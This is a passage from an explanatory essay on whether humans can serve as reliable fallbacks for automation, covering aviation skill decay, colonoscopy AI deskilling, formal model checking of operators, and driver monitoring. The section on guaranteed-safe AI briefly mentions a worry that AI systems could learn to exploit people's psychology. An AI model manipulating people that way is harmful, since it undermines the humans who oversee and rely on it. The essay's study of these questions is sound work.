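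In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game and prove that the pilot always has some maneuver that avoids a near mid-air collision, whatever the other aircraft does within set limits. If the other aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to an eighth of g, the pilot needs three-eighths of g instead of a quarter to follow the winning strategy. The theorem establishes only that a safe choice exists, so, as Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee safety if the pilot isn't paying attention.

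Later work can inherit these assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which studies how to modify verified models without repeating the whole proof, uses ACAS X as an example and starts from the simplest version of the theorem, in which the pilot responds immediately.

### Rescues and better designs

Accident reports make human fallback look worse than it is, because successful rescues seldom lead to investigations. The NTSB describes three flights with the MCAS fault, two of which crashed. Investigators examined the other, the first Lion Air flight, because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. The three flights therefore don't show that pilots fail two times in three.

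The earlier crew saved the aircraft, though not in the way Boeing had assumed. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. According to the NTSB, he told an engineer after landing about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts, but the NTSB does not mention him reporting the repeated nose-down movements. If crews leave out what they did to save the flight, an airline may record a faulty sensor without learning how close the aircraft came to crashing.

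Collision avoidance systems make some allowance for imperfect responses. If a pilot responds late, weakly or not at all, TCAS II and ACAS X can both strengthen the instruction or reverse its direction. ACAS X's table also accounts for whether the pilot was complying a moment earlier, and according to the FAA, ACAS X allows for uncertainty about what the other aircraft's pilot will do. Measured compliance below 100% therefore doesn't invalidate the whole design, but it limits how often a proof that assumes compliance applies.

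Experience in service has also led to changes. In TCAS II version 7.0, the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always required pilots to reduce their vertical speed, but some unintentionally did the opposite. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists these responses among the reasons for a new version, along with flaws in how the system reversed its instructions. Version 7.1 improved the reversals and, as the FAA explains, changed the wording to "Level off, level off" to make the required action clearer.

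## Do unused skills fade, and can practice keep them?

An airline pilot can spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit and fly very few of them by hand. The autopilot moves the controls, a flight management computer follows the route, and other software monitors the instruments for faults. Pilots who notice a failure immediately may still handle it badly if they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. Skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of practice, can therefore make a human fallback less reliable even when the operator is not complacent.

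### Hands, procedures and the mental picture

Flying without automation requires hand-eye skill to scan the instruments and move the controls, procedural memory to carry out steps in the right order, and a mental picture of where the aircraft is and what should happen next.

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognize abnormal situations declined significantly.

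Feedback probably explains much of the difference. When an aircraft drifts left, the pilot sees the drift on the instruments and corrects it. A pilot who forgets a step in a procedure gets no such cue, and the omission may have no visible effect for several minutes. The mental picture is harder still, because a pilot can't learn it in advance. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build the picture and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work."

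*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a similar case in office work. A group of accountants lost an automated accounting system they had used for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in pilots who fly often but leave most of the work to automation. They studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice while keeping on the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two ever practiced with both off, and none practiced navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

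In the simulator, the pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. When they flew an arrival without autopilot or flight director, they strayed off course on one of 48 assigned segments. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven of 48 occasions, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer:

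| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error. The others made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the radio equipment, so forgetting the procedure does not fully explain the errors.

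The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared that altimeter with the others, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude.

Among the 16 pilots, those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates may lose the ability to navigate without it. But pilots who concentrate poorly might both daydream more and make more errors without having lost any skill.

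Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Three of the 16 recalled little initial training in diagnosing puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at it. The copilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice, so a normal crew might have caught some of the errors.

### Recent practice counts for more than long experience

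Other researchers have found more decline in hand-eye skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand without a flight director. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor of their precision than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. A captain with 15,000 hours but little recent practice may therefore fly less precisely than a junior colleague who has flown by hand this month.

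These results are compatible with those from the 747 simulator. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying 300 feet from an altitude, so a pilot whose control had become rough but stayed within those limits would have had a perfect score. Casner and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Ebbatson and others that found some rustiness in manual control but few serious errors.

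In Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument maneuvers without automation, and their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's license. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, which suggests airlines shouldn't rely on asking pilots whether they need practice.

### Skill, surprise and confusing information

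Air France 447 is probably the best-known accident in which pilots failed to fly an aircraft after its automation shut off. In June 2009, ice blocked the probes that measured the Airbus A330's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later.

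Lack of skill is one explanation, since the two copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. But the failure also came without warning, at night, during a routine cruise, and the information in the cockpit was misleading. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to treat as valid, then returned when the copilot eased the nose down, so the correct action appeared to trigger the warning.

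A single accident can't show how much each of these contributed, but the 747 experiment included a similar failure. Casner and colleagues blocked the simulator's probes so that every airspeed indicator was wrong in the same way. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 identified it, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half set it off at least four times, and one 13 times.

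Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, whereas the Air France copilot raised it. Long use of automation therefore doesn't generally make pilots forget the basic response to a stall, although only five of these pilots also added thrust. They had already dealt with two instrument faults that day, so they were probably less startled than the Air France crew. They still got repeated warnings, which suggests that confusing information can cause trouble even when surprise is low.

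Surprise and lack of skill require different training, and an experiment could show which is the main problem. Researchers could give half of a group of pilots extra practice with false airspeed readings, then warn half of those who practiced and half of those who didn't that the failure was coming. If the warned pilots did well even without extra practice, the main problem would be surprise, but if they did well only with it, the main problem would be lack of skill.

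### Doctors on the days without AI

Airlines have used automation for so long that researchers can rarely compare pilots before and after its arrival. Researchers could make this comparison for doctors at four Polish clinics, which introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done before the software was introduced with those done afterwards on days when it was off.

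In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In roughly the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the software (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

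The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software or never see it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take other patients, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have inspected each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

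Detection with the software on was 25.3%, also lower than the original 28.4%, though not significantly. If the software helped and the doctors' performance had changed only on days without it, detection on days with it should have risen above the original rate. Some of the drop may therefore come from workload or the mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

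Even if the software did cause the drop, the drop may not be skill decay. To rule out other effects of time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. The doctors also still did 47% of their colonoscopies without the software, so they had plenty of practice. Lower motivation or concentration, which the researchers also propose, seems a more likely cause.

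A Norwegian trial tested whether any effect lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
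|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp of the type the study counted were 0.93 times as high in the last period as in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a lasting effect of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

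The Norwegian trial does not contradict the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. That would be little help when human operators serve as the fallback, because they usually have to step in while the automation is still in regular use.

Evidence from a Japanese hospital is closer to the Polish situation. The hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and tracked results from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection did not decline in procedures without the software. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve naturally over three years, which could hide a harmful effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts only the Polish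 study as direct evidence of deskilling.

### How pilots practice, and why drivers don't

US rules for private flying reflect the different rates of forgetting. As Casner and colleagues explain, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight, provided there are no passengers. The limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thought, is six months. But limits on inactivity don't help a pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on.

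Airline pilots therefore return regularly to the simulator, where the FAA has required them since 2019 to practice flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings. But repeating a familiar exercise may not be enough. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had practiced puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few well-known failures, so pilots learn those failures but not how to diagnose a new one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has promoted training that replaces some of the fixed maneuvers with varied scenarios.

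Pilots can also practice on ordinary flights. In 2013, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, both encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. But Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while following a flight director is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest more frequent periods of short-haul flying for long-haul crews, who make few landings.

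Airlines don't always make it easy for pilots to practice manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that some company policies restrict it and that pilots worry it will trigger alerts in the flight data their employer monitors. According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*, an ICAO working group found that training and guidance had not kept up with advances in cockpit technology. The group concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills.

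Medicine has even fewer ways to prevent skill loss. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now."

Ordinary drivers have no comparable requirements. Most never take another driving test or use a simulator after getting their license, and a carmaker can't order customers to practice. For now, they get practice anyway, because they drive by hand wherever the automation doesn't work or they choose not to use it. In the General Motors data on Super Cruise, even owners who used the system drove about 60% of the eligible miles without it.

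That protection will shrink as automation covers more roads. If drivers resemble pilots, their steering should last better than their ability to predict what surrounding traffic will do. People who learn to drive in highly automated cars are a greater concern, because the evidence that hand-eye skill survives comes from people who had already mastered it.

### Handing work back on purpose

A system could build practice into the job by returning some work to the human while everything is going well. Researchers call this adaptive allocation. The system may return work on a schedule, when the person's performance falls, or when a physiological signal suggests their attention is fading.

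Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried the first two methods in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier complacency experiments, with automation monitoring the gauges. Midway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the monitoring for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Both groups caught significantly more of the automation's failures after it resumed monitoring. The experiment was too short to show how often people would need to take over during months of work.

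Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used brain signals to adjust the level of automation. Fourteen professional controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport for 45 minutes with automation fixed at a high level and 45 minutes with adaptive automation. Software converted electrical activity recorded by scalp electrodes into a vigilance score. Every five minutes, the adaptive system checked the score and either gave the controller more manual work or took it back.

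Vigilance fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes with fixed automation, and by 21.4% with adaptive automation. With adaptive automation, the software classed vigilance as low 39% of the time, compared with 60% with fixed automation, and controllers looked at new aircraft sooner.

The brain-signal result is partly circular, because the same score both triggered the manual work and measured its success. The eye movements are a more independent check, but in manual mode the display highlighted aircraft that the controllers had neglected, which could have drawn their eyes. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure how well the controllers did the job or test whether anyone retained more skill. They also did not compare their system with one that returned work at random times, so using brain signals may have been no better than a simple schedule.

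Triggers based on inattention also hand over work when the person is least ready for it. That may be tolerable if a controller has a minute to respond. In a car at 100 km/h, it would amount to an unplanned takeover, so the automation would have to stay ready to correct the driver's mistakes.

### How much practice is worth its risk?

If the automation is safer than the person, every hour of manual practice on the road or in the air adds risk now in order to reduce it later. Let λ again be the number of failures per hour that need a human, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the chances of no rescue without and with practice. If each manual hour causes *e* more harmful events than an automated hour with a practiced driver, and manual hours make up a share *m* of the total, practice reduces harm overall only if:

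*m* × *e* < λ(*q*₀ − *q*₁)

The table shows the largest share of driving that could be done manually for practice and would still prevent at least as much harm as it causes. The inputs are invented, and *e* is one extra harmful event per 10,000 manual hours throughout.

| Failures needing the driver | Chance of no rescue, without → with practice | Break-even share of manual driving |
|---|---|---|
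| 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.50 → 0.40 | 10% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.50 → 0.48 | 2% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 0.50 → 0.40 | 1% |

As the automation becomes more reliable, practice on real roads gets harder to justify, even though drivers get fewer failures to learn from. Simulators avoid this problem because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. Simulator training still takes time and money, and the skills have to carry over to the real vehicle.

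Colonoscopy data allow a rough estimate of how much practice is worthwhile. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at US veterans' hospitals that received the software and fell by 0.7 points at hospitals that did not. Doctors therefore give up a benefit of about 4.9 points when they practice without it. Suppose the full six-point Polish drop was real, practice could prevent all of it, and the software were unavailable for 1% of patients. Practice would then improve overall detection only if it took up less than about 1.2% of colonoscopies, or five a year for a doctor who does 400. The Polish doctors worked without the software far more often than that, and their detection rate still fell.

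For drivers, the least certain input is *q*₀ − *q*₁, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of manual driving improves the response to a rare failure, or how long the improvement lasts. The value of *e* for planned practice is also unknown. Drivers could practice only on quiet roads in good weather, which would be safer than ordinary manual driving but might teach them less about the situations in which the automation fails.

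## Can a formal model include the operator?

The roadworks proof makes only one assumption about the driver, that braking starts within four seconds. It does not model a driver who looks up and misreads the situation, forgets to check the next lane, or responds more slowly after months of uneventful trips. Researchers have built more detailed formal models of the operator and often analyze them by model checking.

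In model checking, an engineer describes a system as a set of variables, such as the car's lane and whether the automation is on, plus rules for how those variables can change. Each combination of values is a state. A program applies the rules in every possible order until it has explored every state the system can reach. If a state violates the specification, the program returns a counterexample, which lists the steps that led there. If no state does, the specification holds for the model. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) describes this method as useful for systems with human operators, where failures are hard to anticipate because they come from unexpected interactions between the parts. Model checking covers all the interactions in the model, while a simulator experiment covers only a few, but it uses a simplified model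 of a person instead of real people.

### When the pilot's picture is wrong

Mode confusion occurs when an automated system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyzes a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed a function called altitude capture that would end the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. That cancelled the leveling-off, and nothing remained to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500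 feet.

Rushby's model has only three variables: the autopilot's climb mode, whether altitude capture is armed, and whether the pilot believes the climb will stop at the chosen altitude. The specification requires that the pilot's belief always match what the autopilot will do. The program found a counterexample in 0.24 seconds, and it was the same sequence of events that had surprised the captain.

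Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by studying a specification by hand, and had proposed a repair. When Rushby made the equivalent changes to the model, the program found a new problem, in which a pilot who selected "altitude hold" would disarm altitude capture without realizing it. Further changes removed every mismatch. Rushby doesn't claim that the model matches the real autopilot, but the example shows that engineers can check with little effort whether a repair creates a new mismatch.

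Rushby then modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced numerous errors. To remove them, Rushby added a light that shows when altitude capture is armed, had the pilot read it before every action, and required the belief to be correct only after the pilot acts. The result covers a forgetful pilot who always reads the light, but not one who has stopped reading it because it has never shown anything unexpected. Some displays don't help even an attentive pilot. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann, who describe an autopilot whose pilots could not accurately predict the effects of some of their actions.

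Some of the event sequences in Rushby's model are physically impossible, such as reaching the chosen altitude before getting close to it. They don't undermine a safety result, because if none of the model's behaviors violates the specification, none of the physically possible ones among them does either. They may, however, cause the program to report problems that could never occur.

### Turning a task into a state machine

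The pilot in Rushby's model has beliefs but no task, and can press any button at any time. Human-factors engineers usually describe operators by what they are trying to do, using task-analytic models. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a language for such models, the Enhanced Operator Function Model, and a program that translates them for a model checker.

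An engineer first divides each goal into activities, then into smaller activities, until only single actions remain, such as pressing a pedal. The engineer also states how the parts combine, for example that the driver must do all of them in order or exactly one of them. Each activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. A driver may start accelerating if the car is below the desired speed, and finishes when it reaches that speed.

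The translation turns every activity into a small state machine that is ready, executing or done. An activity starts executing when its turn comes and its starting condition holds, and it is done when its finishing condition holds. The engineer then combines the operator model with separate models of the controls, the automation, the surroundings and the operator's goal, and the model checker explores the combined model.

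Bolton and colleagues modeled a driver who uses cruise control while approaching a traffic light. The specification was that the car never enters the intersection on a red light. In the counterexample, the driver switches on cruise control and later speeds up to let another car merge behind. When the light turns yellow, the driver releases the accelerator, feels the car slow down, and does nothing more, assuming that the car is rolling to a stop. But the car slows only to its cruising speed and runs the red light.

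The driver had followed the prescribed task throughout. When Bolton and colleagues added an indicator for cruise control and had the driver check it, the specification held.

The modeled driver could see and attend to all the available information at every moment, but did not remember switching on cruise control. Bolton and colleagues point out that giving the driver a perfect memory would have hidden the problem. If an engineer models the operator as more capable than real people are, a valid proof about the model can therefore be wrong about the car.

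### Adding slips

The cruise-control driver makes no mistakes in carrying out the task. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass model mistakes by letting the operator ignore the conditions attached to activities. An operator who ignores a finishing condition may skip an activity or end it too early. One who ignores a repeat condition may repeat the activity, and one who ignores a starting condition may do it at the wrong time. The program generates these slips automatically, so it can find dangerous ones that the analyst didn't anticipate.

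Bolton and Bass tested the method on a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medication. A clinician programs the dose, the minimum delay between doses and the hourly limit. The specification requires all three values to match the prescription whenever the pump is delivering treatment.

| Version of the pump or procedure | Slips allowed | States visited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
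| Original | 0 | 4,072,083 | Holds |
| Original | 1 | 1,591,373 | Fails |
| Pump requires a review before starting | 1 | 43,033,617 | Holds |
| Hospital tells staff to review | 1 | 44,532,648 | Holds |
| Pump requires a review before starting | 2 | 98,736,453 | Fails |
| Hospital tells staff to review | 2 | 3,655,441 | Fails |

The failed checks could visit fewer states because the program stops at the first counterexample. In the counterexample with one slip allowed, the clinician forgot to change the delay and pressed "enter." Either kind of review would catch that. The counterexamples with two slips included an unlikely confusion between screens, so Bolton and Bass removed that slip and reran the checks, but both versions still failed. On the pump that required a review, the clinician skipped the delay both while programming the pump and during the review.

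The limit on slips keeps the model useful, because an operator who could make any number of them would be almost unconstrained. But a limit of one is reassuring only if two slips together are much less likely than one. Suppose a clinician skips the delay once in 100 times and the review equally often. If the two slips are independent, both happen once in 10,000 times. If a clinician who skips the delay also skips the review half the time, both happen once in 200 times. Staff who have never seen a review catch an error may well skim it, which would make the second slip more likely.

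The method covers only lapses of attention by people who know how to do the task. Bolton and Bass leave for future work what psychologists call mistakes, which people make because they don't know the right thing to do. A driver whose skills had faded might make such mistakes.

### A handover with twelve states

The roadworks example is small enough to check by hand. It needs only three variables: the time since the takeover request, whether the lane to the right is free, and what the driver has done so far. The prescribed driver looks up after two seconds, has checked the right lane by three, and at four moves over if the lane is free or brakes if it is occupied. We assume that two seconds are enough to change lanes. The specification is that the car hits neither the roadworks nor another vehicle.

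This model has eight reachable states, four with the lane free and four with it occupied, and the specification holds in all of them. If the driver may skip the lane check, the model gains four more states, because a driver who hasn't checked might either move over or brake, whether or not the lane is free. In one of these states, the car moves into an occupied lane. The table also includes a driver who checks the lane twice.

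| Driver | Acts after | Right lane free | Right lane occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prescribed steps | 4 s | Moves over | Stops 19 m short of the roadworks |
| Skips the check | 3 s | Moves over or stops safely | Stops safely or hits the other vehicle |
| Checks twice | 5 s | Moves over | Hits the roadworks at about 37 km/h |

The driver who skips the check acts a second sooner, so an experiment that recorded only takeover time would have counted skipping it as an improvement. The driver who checks twice is more careful than the procedure requires, and may crash because of the extra check. Testing only the original assumption that the driver brakes within four seconds would have revealed the problem with checking twice, but not the problem with skipping the check.

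But the model doesn't show how often drivers skip the check. If drivers skip it in 10% of handovers, half of those drivers move over, and the lane is occupied half the time, then 2.5% of handovers end in a collision. Calculating such figures requires a probabilistic model.

### How likely is each behavior?

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state, not only whether it can. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used experimental data to build a model of drivers for this kind of analysis. Because limited data can't establish exact probabilities, the model gives each change of state a range. This let them verify statements about attentive and distracted drivers that hold across the whole range. Lu Feng and colleagues modeled a person who helps control a surveillance drone, and calculated mission plans that account for the operator's workload, fatigue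 and proficiency.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* models the first seconds after a handover in more detail. Its simulated driver learns by trial and error to drive well despite human limitations. It judges distances imprecisely, especially long ones, gives extra weight to objects that are approaching quickly, and acts after a delay. Four parameters control how strong these limitations are. During a real takeover, software continually updates the parameters to match the human driver's steering and pedal use.

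In a study with 41 people, this adaptive model predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than a version with fixed parameters. The estimated parameters also tracked changes in the drivers' eye movements, which suggests the parameters reflect something real about the driver. Such predictions could be used to time a car's assistance.

Fatigue reflects how much work the operator has done, and the takeover model adapts to what the driver did a moment ago. But neither fatigue nor any of the four takeover parameters represents how often the automation has worked before. A driver on the first trip and one on the five-hundredth would differ in the model only if someone measured them separately and entered different values.

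### Adding a variable for trust

An engineer could add that history to the handover model as a trust variable. Suppose trust is low, medium or high, and drivers skip the lane check in 2%, 10% or 30% of handovers respectively. After each uneventful trip, trust has a 5% chance of rising one level, and after a failure it returns to low. With these invented figures, the model settles into the following pattern.

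| Failures | Time at high trust | Chance of skipping the check | Failures with a skipped check, per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 20 trips | 24% | 11% | 530 |
| 1 per 200 trips | 83% | 26% | 130 |
| 1 per 2,000 trips | 98% | 30% | 15 |

The model now calculates the chance that the driver fails instead of taking it as a fixed input. The first tenfold improvement in the automation's reliability cuts dangerous cases only about fourfold, because drivers spend more time at high trust. The next tenfold improvement cuts them almost ninefold, because trust is already near its maximum.

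Adding this variable can at most triple the number of states, which a computer can handle easily. The data are much harder to get. If drivers at low trust skip the check 2% of the time, researchers would need to observe about 750 independent handovers at that trust level alone to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. They would also have to follow the same drivers for months to learn how quickly the drivers change, and record enough failures to see what happens afterwards.

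A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for observing behavior. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people's stated trust recovered after a failure, but they continued to check the automation more thoroughly than people who hadn't seen one. A model with a single trust variable couldn't reproduce both results. A better model might add a variable for whether the person has seen the automation fail, or it could leave out stated trust and track how often the person checks.

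### Allowing for many possible people

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest avoiding these probability estimates by having the world model specify a set of possible behaviors for each person and having the verifier check the safety specification against every one. An engineer could also model different parts of the system with different degrees of rigor, such as the brakes precisely and the driver loosely.

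Like Rushby's loose rules, the set may include things that nobody would actually do. The ACAS X proof already treats pilots this way.

This works well when people are a source of disturbance. If a car can avoid a collision whatever nearby drivers do, within broad limits, nobody has to predict which of them will brake. Adding behaviors to the set makes the proof more cautious, but if the set is too broad, the car may have no action that is safe against all of them.

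A human fallback is different, because the safety argument depends on the person doing something helpful. A guarantee that covers every behavior in a set can be no better than the outcome of the worst one. If the set includes a driver who does nothing, the car must be safe without a driver, so including one doesn't strengthen the proof. It could even make safety harder to prove, because the set may also include a driver who steers into an occupied lane. Excluding these behaviors means assuming that the driver will respond adequately, which is the point in dispute.

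An engineer can reduce the difficulty by including inaction in the model but assuming a limit on how often it occurs. Suppose drivers do nothing after at most 5% of takeover requests, the car always crashes when they do nothing, and every other behavior in the set is safe. The proof then shows that at most 5% of requests end in a crash, compared with 100% without a driver. The disputed assumption is now a number that researchers can measure. That number can still change after they measure it, and if the true limit rises to 15%, the bound on crashes also rises to 15%.

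### Can the set be both complete and useful?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that engineers can construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a set of behaviors that includes everything people might really do and may also include things they wouldn't do. A set containing every physically possible action is sound but usually too broad to prove anything useful, and the critics think it is implausible that researchers will find a sound set narrow enough to be useful. They also worry about AI systems that might learn to exploit people's psychology, which would be much harder to model than a driver's use of two pedals and a steering wheel.

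Defenders reply that a model can be sound without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. An engineer may be able to set an upper bound on how hard a driver can brake without predicting whether the driver will brake. Defenders also point to monitoring while the system runs, which critics say would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection seems too strong, since the guarantee applies only to the model, and monitoring can detect when the model is wrong.

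The defenders concede that their approach is less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless those actions average out across a large group, and they see better prospects in areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. A single driver's response to a takeover request is one of the less suitable problems. Across a manufacturer's 10,000 cars, the share of drivers who fail to respond should be more predictable than any one driver's response, but averaging removes only the differences between drivers. If months of reliable automation make most owners less attentive, their errors don't cancel out, and a larger fleet only allows a more precise estimate of the changed failure rate.

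## Can a driver monitor enforce the assumption of attention?

If a proof assumes that the driver is watching the road, a carmaker can check this while the car is moving with a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive. If the driver is not, the system can give a warning, withdraw the automation or slow the car down. The proof then no longer has to assume that the driver is always attentive, as long as the system detects inattention soon enough and responds safely.

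### Sensors, timers and lockouts

No sensor measures attention directly. Some cars use a torque sensor, which detects small turning forces on the steering wheel, to infer that the driver is holding it. This is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road, and the sensor can go long periods without detecting any torque. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in which Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

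Cameras give more direct evidence by tracking the driver's head and eyes. A system needs to track both, because head tracking alone would miss a driver who looks away mainly by moving the eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft test protocol from the European car-safety rating programme, calls this a "lizard" movement, and calls it an "owl" movement when the driver mainly turns the head.

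The software usually combines the sensor with a timer. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column assigns the driver's gaze to zones, and only gaze at the windshield counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five straight seconds, a warning appears, usually with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to 10 km/h or a stop.

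Some systems also lock out drivers who ignore the warnings. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on steering torque to monitor the driver. The car first flashes a light, then beeps once, then twice. Finally, it sounds a continuous tone and slows down, and the driver loses automated steering for the rest of the trip.

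Even a perfect gaze sensor would not show whether the driver understands the situation. In Swedish test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes looking at the road from understanding the scene, intending to intervene and being able to control the car. Feng imagines a car near roadworks that asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver might say this because they understand the road, but also out of politeness or confidence in the car.

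### Six glances in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency braking to work in such conditions either. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the driver.

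The monitoring system recorded his gaze for the last five seconds, while the car covered about 167 metres. The table is based on the assumption that the first glance began when the recording did.

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Ford's timer at the end | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
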